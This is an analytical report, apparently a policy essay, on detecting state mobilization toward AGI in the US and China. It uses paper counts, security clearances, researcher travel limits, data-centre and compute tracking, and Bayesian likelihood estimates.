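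Flerov inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb when papers on fission stopped appearing in journals, relying on his memory of who used to write about the subject. Anyone can now use public databases of papers to look for researchers who have stopped publishing, and should do so more carefully than he could.

The best way to start looking for limits on publication is to track individual authors. An analyst can list everyone who published at least two papers on a narrow topic in a fixed period, such as 2023 and 2024, and follow what each person does afterward. Some will have changed employer, moved into management or lost interest. Researchers who join a frontier lab commonly stop publishing. It is more suggestive of a restriction when a researcher stays in the same job and still writes about other things but drops that one topic, and more so when ten researchers drop it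 in the same quarter.

Paper counts need to cover narrow topics, because broad ones hide a drop in sensitive papers. In late 2026, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, which it says are unrelated to the weaknesses it reported. A count of all its cryptography papers that autumn could therefore have been higher than usual while its sensitive work was reportedly on hold. Counts also need to allow for chance. If a group usually publishes 20 papers a quarter, random variation has a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5, so a quarter with 12 papers is within two standard deviations of normal, but one with 4 is not. The real margin is wider because papers cluster around conference deadlines. It is therefore better to compare each quarter with the same quarter in earlier years.

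Each lab then needs a comparison. A simple measure is

excess change = (lab's papers on the topic now ÷ before) ÷ (comparison group's papers now ÷ before)

Suppose one lab's papers on training methods fall from 40 a year to 10, a ratio of 0.25, while a competitor's fall from 30 to 9, a ratio of 0.30. The excess change is 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83. The first lab has published only 17% less than its competitor's trend would predict, and something common to both labs explains the rest of the decline.

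That common cause could still be the state, if officials had silenced both. So the observer needs comparisons with university groups working on the same topic, labs in other countries, and a topic with similar commercial value that no intelligence agency would care about, such as making video generation cheaper.

Even a careful count of papers is slow to show a pause. Google's cryptography work reportedly stopped in November, and the press knew by 6 December. A count would have taken much longer to show this, because one missing month would not have stood out in any database and papers already in the queue would have kept appearing.

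### Trade secrets and state secrets

AI labs were already withholding details of their methods in 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published that March, left out the model's size, design, training data and computing power, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers it considered strategic for up to six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers rate AI companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The scoring rules changed between editions, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but a decline is consistent with the OpenAI and DeepMind examples.

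Commercial secrecy is normal, so a further general decline in papers about training would be likely whether or not a government was mobilizing. If the probability of a decline is 0.9 with mobilization and 0.8 without it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which makes the decline very weak evidence of mobilization.

Commercial and state secrecy differ in what they hide. A company conceals its methods but advertises its results, because results attract customers and investors. The GPT-4 report gave many exam scores but no details of how OpenAI had built the model. A state may want to hide the results as well, since a rival that learns something is possible knows where to direct its research. If a lab stopped announcing capabilities that would plainly have helped it sell its product, commercial motives would be a poor explanation for the silence.

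Competing companies have different products and different reasons to publish, so if several stop publishing on one subject within weeks of each other, something outside the companies has probably changed. It would be stronger evidence if university researchers with nothing to sell also withdrew papers or cancelled talks on that subject. A shared safety concern could have the same effect, as when biologists have agreed to withhold dangerous results, but then someone usually explains the decision publicly.

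Suppose that three competing labs and several university groups all stop reporting methods and results on one part of frontier training in the same quarter, without explanation. Perhaps 30% of mobilizing governments would cause this, and it would happen for other reasons 3% of the time. Because it is 10 times as likely under mobilization, it would raise a 10% estimate that the government is mobilizing to about 53%.

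The cryptography pause had some of these features. Three competitors reportedly stopped work on the same subject within about two months, and two of them withheld important results until December. An observer would have been right to suspect state involvement but wrong to conclude that the state was building AGI, so it is as important to consider which subject has gone quiet as why.

China's leading labs often release their models' weights along with detailed technical reports, partly to win users abroad. If several of them stopped doing both at about the same time, the change would be easier to see than a similar change in America, where labs are already less open. Analysts would still need to check the commercial explanation, because a Chinese lab that caught up with its American competitors would have the same reasons they do to stop giving its work away.

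## Clearances, recruitment and travel limits for researchers

A government that wants to keep research secret needs some control over the researchers. The United States relies mainly on security clearances, while China also limits foreign travel. Both governments use these tools for many purposes unrelated to AGI, so an observer has to know what ordinary use looks like.

### How American clearances work

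A personnel clearance lets one person see classified information, and a facility clearance does the same for a company or site. Neither a person nor a company can apply for its own, as *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?* explains, because somebody else has to show a need for it. The usual steps are:

1. An agency prepares a contract that involves classified information and sets out the security requirements in a form called the DD 254.
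2. The agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal vetting, checks that the need is genuine.
3. DCSA examines the company's foreign ownership and vets its senior managers, then clears the company.
4. The company sponsors the employees who will do the classified work. DCSA investigates each of them and decides.
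5. If the company is to keep secrets on its own premises, officials also have to approve the rooms and computers.

According to *Facility security clearance basics*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, a company's request for a facility clearance is based on a DD 254, the form that specifies a contract's security classification requirements. A lab therefore can't get its researchers cleared as a precaution. If a whole training team has clearances, a government agency has probably declared that the team needs classified information.

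DCSA took an average of 243 days to clear a contractor's employee for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret, according to figures that ClearanceJobs, a website for cleared workers, reported in September 2026. In both cases the decision took longer than the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, an official summary for mid-2026, gives only 60 days for Top Secret cases, but that figure covers just the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth.

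DCSA doesn't publish a processing time for facility clearances. It handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and sends 67% back as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. Accrediting secure premises can take even longer. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record industry representatives complaining in March 2026 that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. A lab starting from nothing would normally need well over a year to open a cleared site.

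A government in a hurry can get around clearance delays. The Performance Accountability Council's rough estimate is that about 80% of the workers whom agencies vet can start on a preliminary decision. A pilot programme described in the ISOO minutes lets small contractors and universities do secret work on a provider's systems without building their own. The president can also grant clearances before background checks are finished. President Trump gave White House staff temporary Top Secret clearances this way on his first day back in office in January 2025. A similar order for a frontier lab's researchers would be a strong indicator of mobilization, because ordinary contractors have to wait.

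People with a clearance can see information classified at that level only if they also need it for their work. Many companies with a facility clearance keep no classified information in their own buildings and send their staff to work at an agency's site.

### Why a few cleared employees mean little

Cleared staff at an AI lab are weak evidence that the government is mobilizing. More than 13,000 industry organizations use the government's vetting system, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), and the government continuously monitors the records of roughly 984,000 people in industry. Any lab that runs its models on classified networks needs employees who are cleared to enter the rooms that house the computers. A job posting for such an engineer shows that the lab has a government customer, which outsiders usually know already. If a lab has a 98% chance of employing some cleared staff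 under mobilization and a 95% chance without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, and finding cleared staff raises a 10% estimate of mobilization to only about 10.3%.

Job notices are still the best place to look because they describe the work. A company may not advertise its facility clearance, but it may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. There is no public register of cleared companies, and the DD 254 form seldom becomes public, although a contract announcement may mention classified work. A publicly traded company with large foreign shareholders might also have to disclose an agreement that denies those shareholders access to its classified contracts.

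Official statistics are much less useful. DCSA's pending caseload rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by mid-year. The Performance Accountability Council attributes the rise to alerts about existing clearance holders and to extra requests from the military and other agencies, some of them for seasonal hiring. If 500 AI researchers had joined that queue, they would have made up a third of one per cent of it. The published count of cleared defence personnel also omits the NSA and three other intelligence agencies. *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that the Government Accountability Office found 86% of agencies' data on waiting times inaccurate, so those figures are doubtful too.

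The same kind of trace can be weak or strong depending on whose work it covers.

| Trace | Ordinary version | Version that would mean more |
|---|---|---|
| Job notice | an engineer who installs models at an agency needs a clearance | a researcher who designs the lab's main training runs needs one |
| Cleared site | an office near Washington, or a room for adapting models to an agency's data | the place where the lab trains its next general model |
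| Former intelligence officers | they guard buildings and look for spies | they decide which research gets computing power |
| Foreign staff | checks that depend on what each person can access | citizens-only training teams, with exceptions for named people |

Clearances for core training staff matter most as evidence of mobilization, because a normal defence contract gives these staff no reason to see secrets. Suppose that 25% of mobilizing governments would visibly require these clearances, but only 2% of other governments would. The likelihood ratio is then 12.5, which would raise a 10% estimate that a government is mobilizing to about 58%. These percentages are guesses, and the 2% figure could easily be too low, because officials might clear senior researchers simply to brief them about foreign spies. At 5%, the ratio falls to 5 and the updated estimate to about 36%. Clearances for several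 hundred engineers would be much more convincing than clearances for a dozen chief scientists, who might only be getting such briefings. The NSA reportedly wants clearances for AI cryptography work, which would cover researchers but only in one subject.

### Intelligence officers at the labs

None of the frontier labs seems to have published how many of its employees hold clearances, but their security hires are better documented. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building closed to other employees,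 and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Labs that expect spies have plenty of reason to hire former counterintelligence staff, even without a government plan. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. They can tell labs what officials want and tell officials what labs can do. But as former officials, they can't give orders on the government's behalf, so it would be a stronger sign of mobilization if a serving official took a post inside a lab with a say over training.

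The movement of researchers from labs into government gets too little attention. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most American experts in AI security work outside government and that existing hiring and clearance routes can't bring them in quickly during a crisis. One of the more promising routes, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost, but it mainly covers universities, other governments and non-profits. An administration would probably need a new hiring power to put several hundred lab engineers on its own payroll, but not if they stayed on company payrolls as part of a consortium. Any new power would appear in a statute or a notice from the federal personnel office.

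### Foreign researchers

Only US citizens can normally get a security clearance, but roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, according to an estimate cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Many of them are now citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share, but nobody has published that figure.

From 12 to 30 June 2026, US export controls on Anthropic's models worked much like a citizenship rule. They covered every foreign person, including those inside the United States, so Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees' access. According to a report relayed by Just Security, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order.

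The government has also offered to help labs keep such employees. The presidential memorandum of 5 June, which told agencies to help secure advanced models, lists help with vetting staff. Just Security proposes stricter checks for employees with more sensitive access. Most employees would face little more than a check of their immigration status and official watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move a model's raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. Government help would matter in California because a company there that pays for an investigative report on a job applicant has to offer the applicant a copy, and counter-intelligence officers don't want to share their reports.

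One would expect graduated vetting of this kind from a government worried about theft. One would also expect demands like the one senators made in a letter, reported by The Washington Times (2026), that Chinese nationals lose access to the national laboratories. The laboratories had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals in recent years.

A general ban on foreign researchers would be more drastic, but it would be ambiguous evidence of mobilization because it would slow the labs down. The Manhattan Project depended on émigrés. Enrico Fermi, who ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, was legally an enemy alien until that October. A government in a hurry would probably make exceptions, so fast citizenship or special waivers for a few dozen named researchers would be stronger evidence than a ban alone.

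### China's travel limits

Chinese officials began by advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Timsina (2025), *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. The officials feared that travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, or that a foreign government might detain them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* noted that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had issued warnings but no formal ban. Coverage dates the Journal's report to either 28 February or 1 March 2025, mostly because it appeared on Friday evening in America, when it was already Saturday in Asia.

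Within about two weeks, news came of firmer measures at DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had surprised American competitors that January. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* relayed a report that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they couldn't leave the country without approval. The lab then had about 130 employees. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear whether the managers or the government had ordered the measure.

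Some later coverage dates the DeepSeek travel controls about a year too late. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, written in May 2026, places them "earlier this year", but Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) had explained them by 17 March 2025. The mistake makes the Chinese response look sudden, when officials had tightened it over about fourteen months.

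On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies now required some AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. ThePrint's version of the report, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), adds that some engineers previously only had to report their plans. Officials were selecting founders, researchers and executives by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. The Next Web also reports that researchers across these firms are handing over their passports, but this claim is less well supported than the approval requirement because ThePrint's text mentions the practice only at state-owned enterprises.

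China then issued a new regulation on entry and exit. The State Council approved it on 29 June, Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July, the government published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). It lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security.

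The regulation doesn't explain the earlier pre-approval rule. Song and Guan, two lawyers who analysed it, write that officials can't use it against people solely because of their job or employer. It shouldn't apply to a researcher who has broken no rule, although a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that its terms are vague and easy to adjust.

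In late September, Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of that report, this was not a blanket ban, but Beijing planned to apply the requirement to more people over time.

### Spies, poachers or a state project

China has for years restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. In 2026 it extended the practice to selected people in private companies. Such limits don't necessarily indicate a crash programme, because China also controls the travel of state executives in industries where it has no such programme, such as banking and steel.

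Fear of losing people and technology explains most of the change. In April 2026 the Chinese government told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had begun in China and moved to Singapore, and stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. The company's move had given officials an obvious reason to control further departures. Rules for families also fit this explanation, since a researcher is less likely to defect if a spouse and children are still in Beijing.

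A government racing to AGI would also have to weigh the risk that ambitious engineers may respond to the limits by leaving earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. Damien Ma of Carnegie China said that for keeping talent, "carrots are more important than sticks" (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

The selection of individuals is the part of these limits that best fits mobilization. To choose people by their importance, officials must have some kind of list, which would be useful if the state later wanted to assign researchers to one project. If 70% of mobilizing governments in China's position would have imposed these limits, and 45% of others, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which would raise a 10% estimate that China is mobilizing to roughly 15%. The evidence would be far stronger if DeepSeek and Alibaba researchers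 began to work together at a state laboratory, if officials restricted job changes inside China, or if AI researchers worked under false names, as engineers on the Chinese chipmaking project did.

### Tracking researchers who fall silent

Rudolf Peierls used university lecture lists to check whether German physicists were still teaching. An observer today could do something similar for AI, with a fixed list of people and several kinds of record for each:

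- Authorship: new papers. Common names, especially in Chinese, make it easy to confuse two people.
- Conferences: speaker lists, reviewing duties and who actually presents a paper. A refused visa can keep an author away as effectively as an exit ban.
- Employment: company pages, professional networking sites, patents and company registrations.
- Public activity: personal websites, code contributions and social media accounts, including Chinese platforms for Chinese researchers.

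The records are most useful in combination. A Chinese researcher who stops speaking abroad but still publishes papers and gives talks in Shanghai is probably under a travel limit but in the same job. One who also stops attending domestic conferences, stops publishing and disappears from the employer's website may have moved to secret work.

Some researchers disappear from public view for private or commercial reasons, such as illness, childcare, early retirement or starting a company that isn't ready to announce itself. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the company published almost nothing in its first year. Naming researchers who disappear could also help foreign spies or harassers, so an observer should publish only totals.

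### How many of 200 would have to vanish?

Suppose an observer chooses 200 researchers with experience of large training runs before looking at what has happened to them. A researcher counts as vanished after six months with no public activity, such as a paper or talk, and no employer that the observer can confirm. The calculation assumes, without measured data, that four per cent of such researchers vanish in a normal six months and that they do so independently of one another.

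The expected number is 200 × 0.04 = 8. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8, so 10 or 11 would be unremarkable. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible total, 16 or more would vanish in about 0.7% of normal six-month periods. Sixteen is the lowest threshold that normal periods would reach less than 1% of the time.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed normal rate:

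| Assumed normal rate in six months | Expected to vanish | Smallest number with a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 10 |
| 4% | 8 | 16 |
| 6% | 12 | 21 |

If the true rate were 6% and the observer believed it was 4%, a threshold of 16 would produce a false alarm about 15% of the time. The observer should therefore first measure the normal rate by applying the same rules to the same kind of researcher over several earlier years. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues leave together. One secretive startup that hired eight people from the list could double the normal total. An observer who saw 16 disappear would need to check whether they had worked for the same company or had the same investors.

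The method would catch a large project more easily than a small one. If the 200 people on the list are a fair sample of 2,000 with the right skills, a state project that took 200 of the 2,000 would take about 20 from the list. If all of them vanished, the total would be around 27. A project that took 40 would remove only about 4 people from the list and bring the total to 12, which could easily be chance.

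Even 16 unexplained disappearances wouldn't prove that a government is mobilizing. If mobilization would produce at least that many 20% of the time, and other causes, such as startups and chance, would do so 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4. A 10% estimate of the probability of mobilization would then rise to about 31%. Finding fewer than 16 would lower it only to about 9%. A project, especially in America, could leave its researchers in their present jobs. Their names would stay on the company website, and if they weren't already publishing, there would be no drop in papers to notice.

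## Compute and electricity reserved for the state

If researchers join a government project without leaving their jobs, observers can't detect it by counting departures, but the project's training runs still need chips and electricity. A site big enough for frontier training is easy to spot in satellite images, but it is much harder to find out who uses it. Private companies also now build so much compute that a government has less and less reason to build its own.

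### What a large training site needs

The research organization Epoch AI ranks AI data centres by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers themselves. In its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. By comparison, the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

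Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so a site needs cooling equipment, usually rows of fan units around the buildings or on their roofs. It also needs a substation and, usually, diesel generators for power cuts. In the United States the generators normally require an air quality permit, which often lists their number and capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Abilene site needs $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers, more land than 450 football pitches and around two years of building. Epoch AI also reports that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is five miles long and a mile wide.

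Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power at $38 billion: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. At that price, the $10 billion minimum for a state AGI effort would pay for about 260 MW, a quarter of New Carlisle's capacity. Even the smallest qualifying effort would therefore be very conspicuous if the state built a new site for it.

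### How large could an American project get?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated what the US government could achieve if it started a national AI project, pooled the private sector's compute and spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They did not predict that it would do so.

They started with money. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA took about 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the Apollo figure for three years. They assumed that 80% would go on hardware, that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year, and that a training run would last 100 days with the chips at 40% of their top speed. A dollar's worth of Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a standard unit, performs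 about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic common in training. So:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 4.4 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The headline estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when the estimate was made and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. As a check, extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American customers gave a stock equal to 27 million H100s and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

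They also thought a single site, the hardest case, could get enough electricity. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. Developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority for equipment.

Seventeen months later, their assumption about money looks too cautious. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, so private companies were already investing at nearly twice the Apollo rate without a national project.

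The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho list 40% utilization among its assumptions, and they apparently assume that a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic also draws 40% of its maximum power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the power draw of a server during training at about 80% of its rating. That would double the requirement to around 15 GW, about as much power as the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have in total.

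No single site will come close by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho's candidates were Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, but neither is among the five largest sites that Epoch AI now expects. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate it would not reach even 7.4 GW until early 2029. To get results sooner, a project would have to link several companies' sites. The five largest planned sites should have about 9.1 GW together by 2028.

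Companies are now spending the money themselves, so a state could contribute mainly by consolidating compute. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI compute under one organization would multiply the largest project's share by four or five. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this increase is equivalent to about one year of growth. A state could therefore get half of the two-year gain by pooling existing sites, and an observer who watched only for new construction could miss it.

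### Five ways for a state to get compute

| Method | Trace | Common rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Build its own machines | budget lines, tenders, construction at government laboratories | science or weapons research |
| Buy priority on company clusters | cloud contracts; other customers wait longer | ordinary procurement |
| Host companies on federal land | lists of sites, requests for proposals, leases, environmental reviews | industrial policy |
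| Requisition company clusters | orders, lawsuits, sudden cancellations for other customers | a war or other emergency |
| Direct chips to chosen firms | export licences, purchasing rules, uneven deliveries | industrial policy |

The US government openly uses the first three. The Energy Department's El Capitan, a supercomputer in California with about 44,500 AMD accelerators, draws roughly 30 MW and mainly simulates nuclear weapons. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a much larger machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. By Parshall's conversion, eight Blackwell chips equal about 18 H100s, so Solstice would equal about 225,000 H100s. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is nearly four times the largest run known in mid-2025, but the servers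 would need only about 180 MW, less than a fifth of New Carlisle's capacity.

Solstice is big enough to train a serious general model, so its allocation of computing time is worth following. The department's laboratories normally divide their machines among hundreds of scientific projects and publish many of the awards. A single award that took up most of Solstice for months would be unusual, and the scientists who lost computing time would probably complain.

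In July 2025 the department also chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land on five bases that autumn. Such a lease gives a company land and perhaps faster permits, but the company still decides what to train. A lease would be better evidence of mobilization if it reserved part of the compute for the government or let officials decide which jobs ran first.

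The largest block of compute publicly set aside for the US government is in the cloud. Since 2014, Amazon has run a Top Secret region, a group of data centres that hold classified data and have no connection to the public internet. Microsoft, Google and Oracle offer similar services. In November 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 GW for government customers, with construction starting in 2026. The sum is close to the cost of that capacity at Epoch AI's figure per gigawatt, so the plan looks realistic.

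The 1.3 GW is more power than any single AI site has today, and five times what the $10 billion minimum would buy. It is still weak evidence of mobilization, because Amazon is spreading the capacity over Top Secret, Secret and unclassified regions, thousands of agencies can rent it, and most of them probably want to run existing models. But a government with 1.3 GW on secure networks could start a large training run there without building anything new, and outsiders would have no obvious way to tell.

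### China's networks and its chips

China has planned computing nationally since 2022 through a programme called East Data, West Computing, which puts data centres in western provinces with cheap land and power. China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 60 "intelligent computing" centres and 633 large data centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). By 2024 the programme had attracted 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, counts more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. It reports that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved have documented military ties.

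About 90% of the organizations have no military tie on record, and large Chinese builders and telecommunications companies often do some defence work, so the military connection is less striking than it sounds. The size of the sites is more informative. Strider and SCSP project total capacity of over 750 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese AI targets usually do, it equals about 760,000 H100s, or an average of about 3,000 at each of 250 sites. Spreading chips out like this fits a programme to give every province a data centre better than one to train a single frontier model, which would concentrate them.

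According to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers*, Bloomberg found tender documents and filings for 36 data centres in China's western deserts that were to hold more than 115,000 advanced Nvidia chips. US export rules barred the sale of these chips to China. A government-backed complex at Yiwu in Xinjiang was to have about 70% of the capacity, and local officials offered free electricity quotas and operating subsidies. The Decoder notes that Bloomberg found no direct evidence of central procurement, so the documents show what local governments and companies hoped to build but don't show that Beijing was assembling a cluster.

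Beijing has more influence over who gets chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun to intervene in how the chipmaker SMIC distributed its scarce output, giving priority to Huawei. The same month, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Both measures fit industrial policy at least as well as mobilization, because they help Chinese chipmakers whether or not anyone trains a frontier model. The restriction on foreign chips probably slows AI development in the short run. An order that took chips from several companies and gave them to one laboratory would be stronger evidence of mobilization.

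So far the results are modest by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The Chinese military's share of compute is the least certain. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* traces the military's demand for chips through its procurement documents, which show what units want to buy but not how much compute they have installed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the equivalent of 45,000 H100s for surveillance, military-related and industrial AI combined. It calls this its least certain figure because military use leaves almost no public trace.

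### How analysts find data centres

Epoch AI's search for Amazon's data centres in Mississippi is typical of how researchers find such sites. The team read in the press that there were some in Madison County, searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. When they looked closer, the buildings matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are detailed enough to show when land clearing starts and roofs go on, and sharper commercial images show individual fans.

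Researchers can estimate a data center's power from its cooling fans. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow given in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. In an early analysis of Microsoft's Fairwater site, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also found that images contradicted company announcements at two sites.

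Heat helps show whether a data centre is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. Analysts can look for that pattern with infrared satellites. Intelligence agencies also have ways to detect underground construction, and a buried data centre would still have to release its heat somewhere.

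Electricity records are the most sensitive method, but they mostly help a government find sites that others are hiding. Parshall studied whether American utilities could find 16 hidden H100s. With cooling, these would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. That constant load could stand out because most businesses use far less electricity at night. A utility in British Columbia looked for cannabis growers who were stealing similar amounts by comparing the power it sent down each line with the total on its customers' meters, and cut the theft by over 80%. But a state hiding its own site could tell the utility to keep quiet, so outsiders would have to rely on what utilities and grid operators publish, such as requests to connect large new customers.

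Analysts can also use chip sales as a check, without having to find the data center. ChinaTalk added up legal sales to China from the sellers' company filings and got the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s. Smuggling makes the true total much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. If the state controlled a third of that median, it would have about as much compute as Solstice.

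### How large could a hidden site be?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a data centre nobody tries to hide can be detected if it has at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. The cooling for a site a tenth as large could be mistaken for that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin because it comes from one study, in which a program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

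Deliberate concealment raises the limit on how much compute can go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible, though hard to conceal at the top of the range. They base their upper bound on chip records. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and analysts could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Using that figure as the upper bound assumes, rather generously, that one government got nearly all of those chips.

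Parshall estimates that a secret project would need about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 MW with cooling, to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years. That load would stand out at an industrial site unless the site used at least five times as much electricity. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, mostly refineries, steel mills, chemical complexes and chip factories, and inspectors could visit them all. Parshall leaves out ordinary data centres because he assumes a treaty under which their owners have declared them. No such treaty exists, so a state would most naturally hide its project in a large data centre.

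The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the largest estimate. A comment on its *Additional research for Plan A* quotes it as saying that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The group assumes that China prepares competently for a year before the two countries sign an agreement to control chips, and that they sign it in the late 2020s, when the world will have many more chips. The estimate covers chips that inspectors would fail to trace, which could be in many places.

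None of these works estimates how long a hidden site would go unnoticed. Parshall's two years is a target for inspectors, based on the longest training run worth starting under a treaty that slows progress. A later run with better hardware and methods would overtake anything longer. He calculates the limit as one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware and algorithms. If hardware improves 1.37-fold and algorithms threefold each year, as he says they do today, the limit is under nine months, and inspectors would have correspondingly less time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions more than a decade, but that is how long a hidden project might take to become dangerous.

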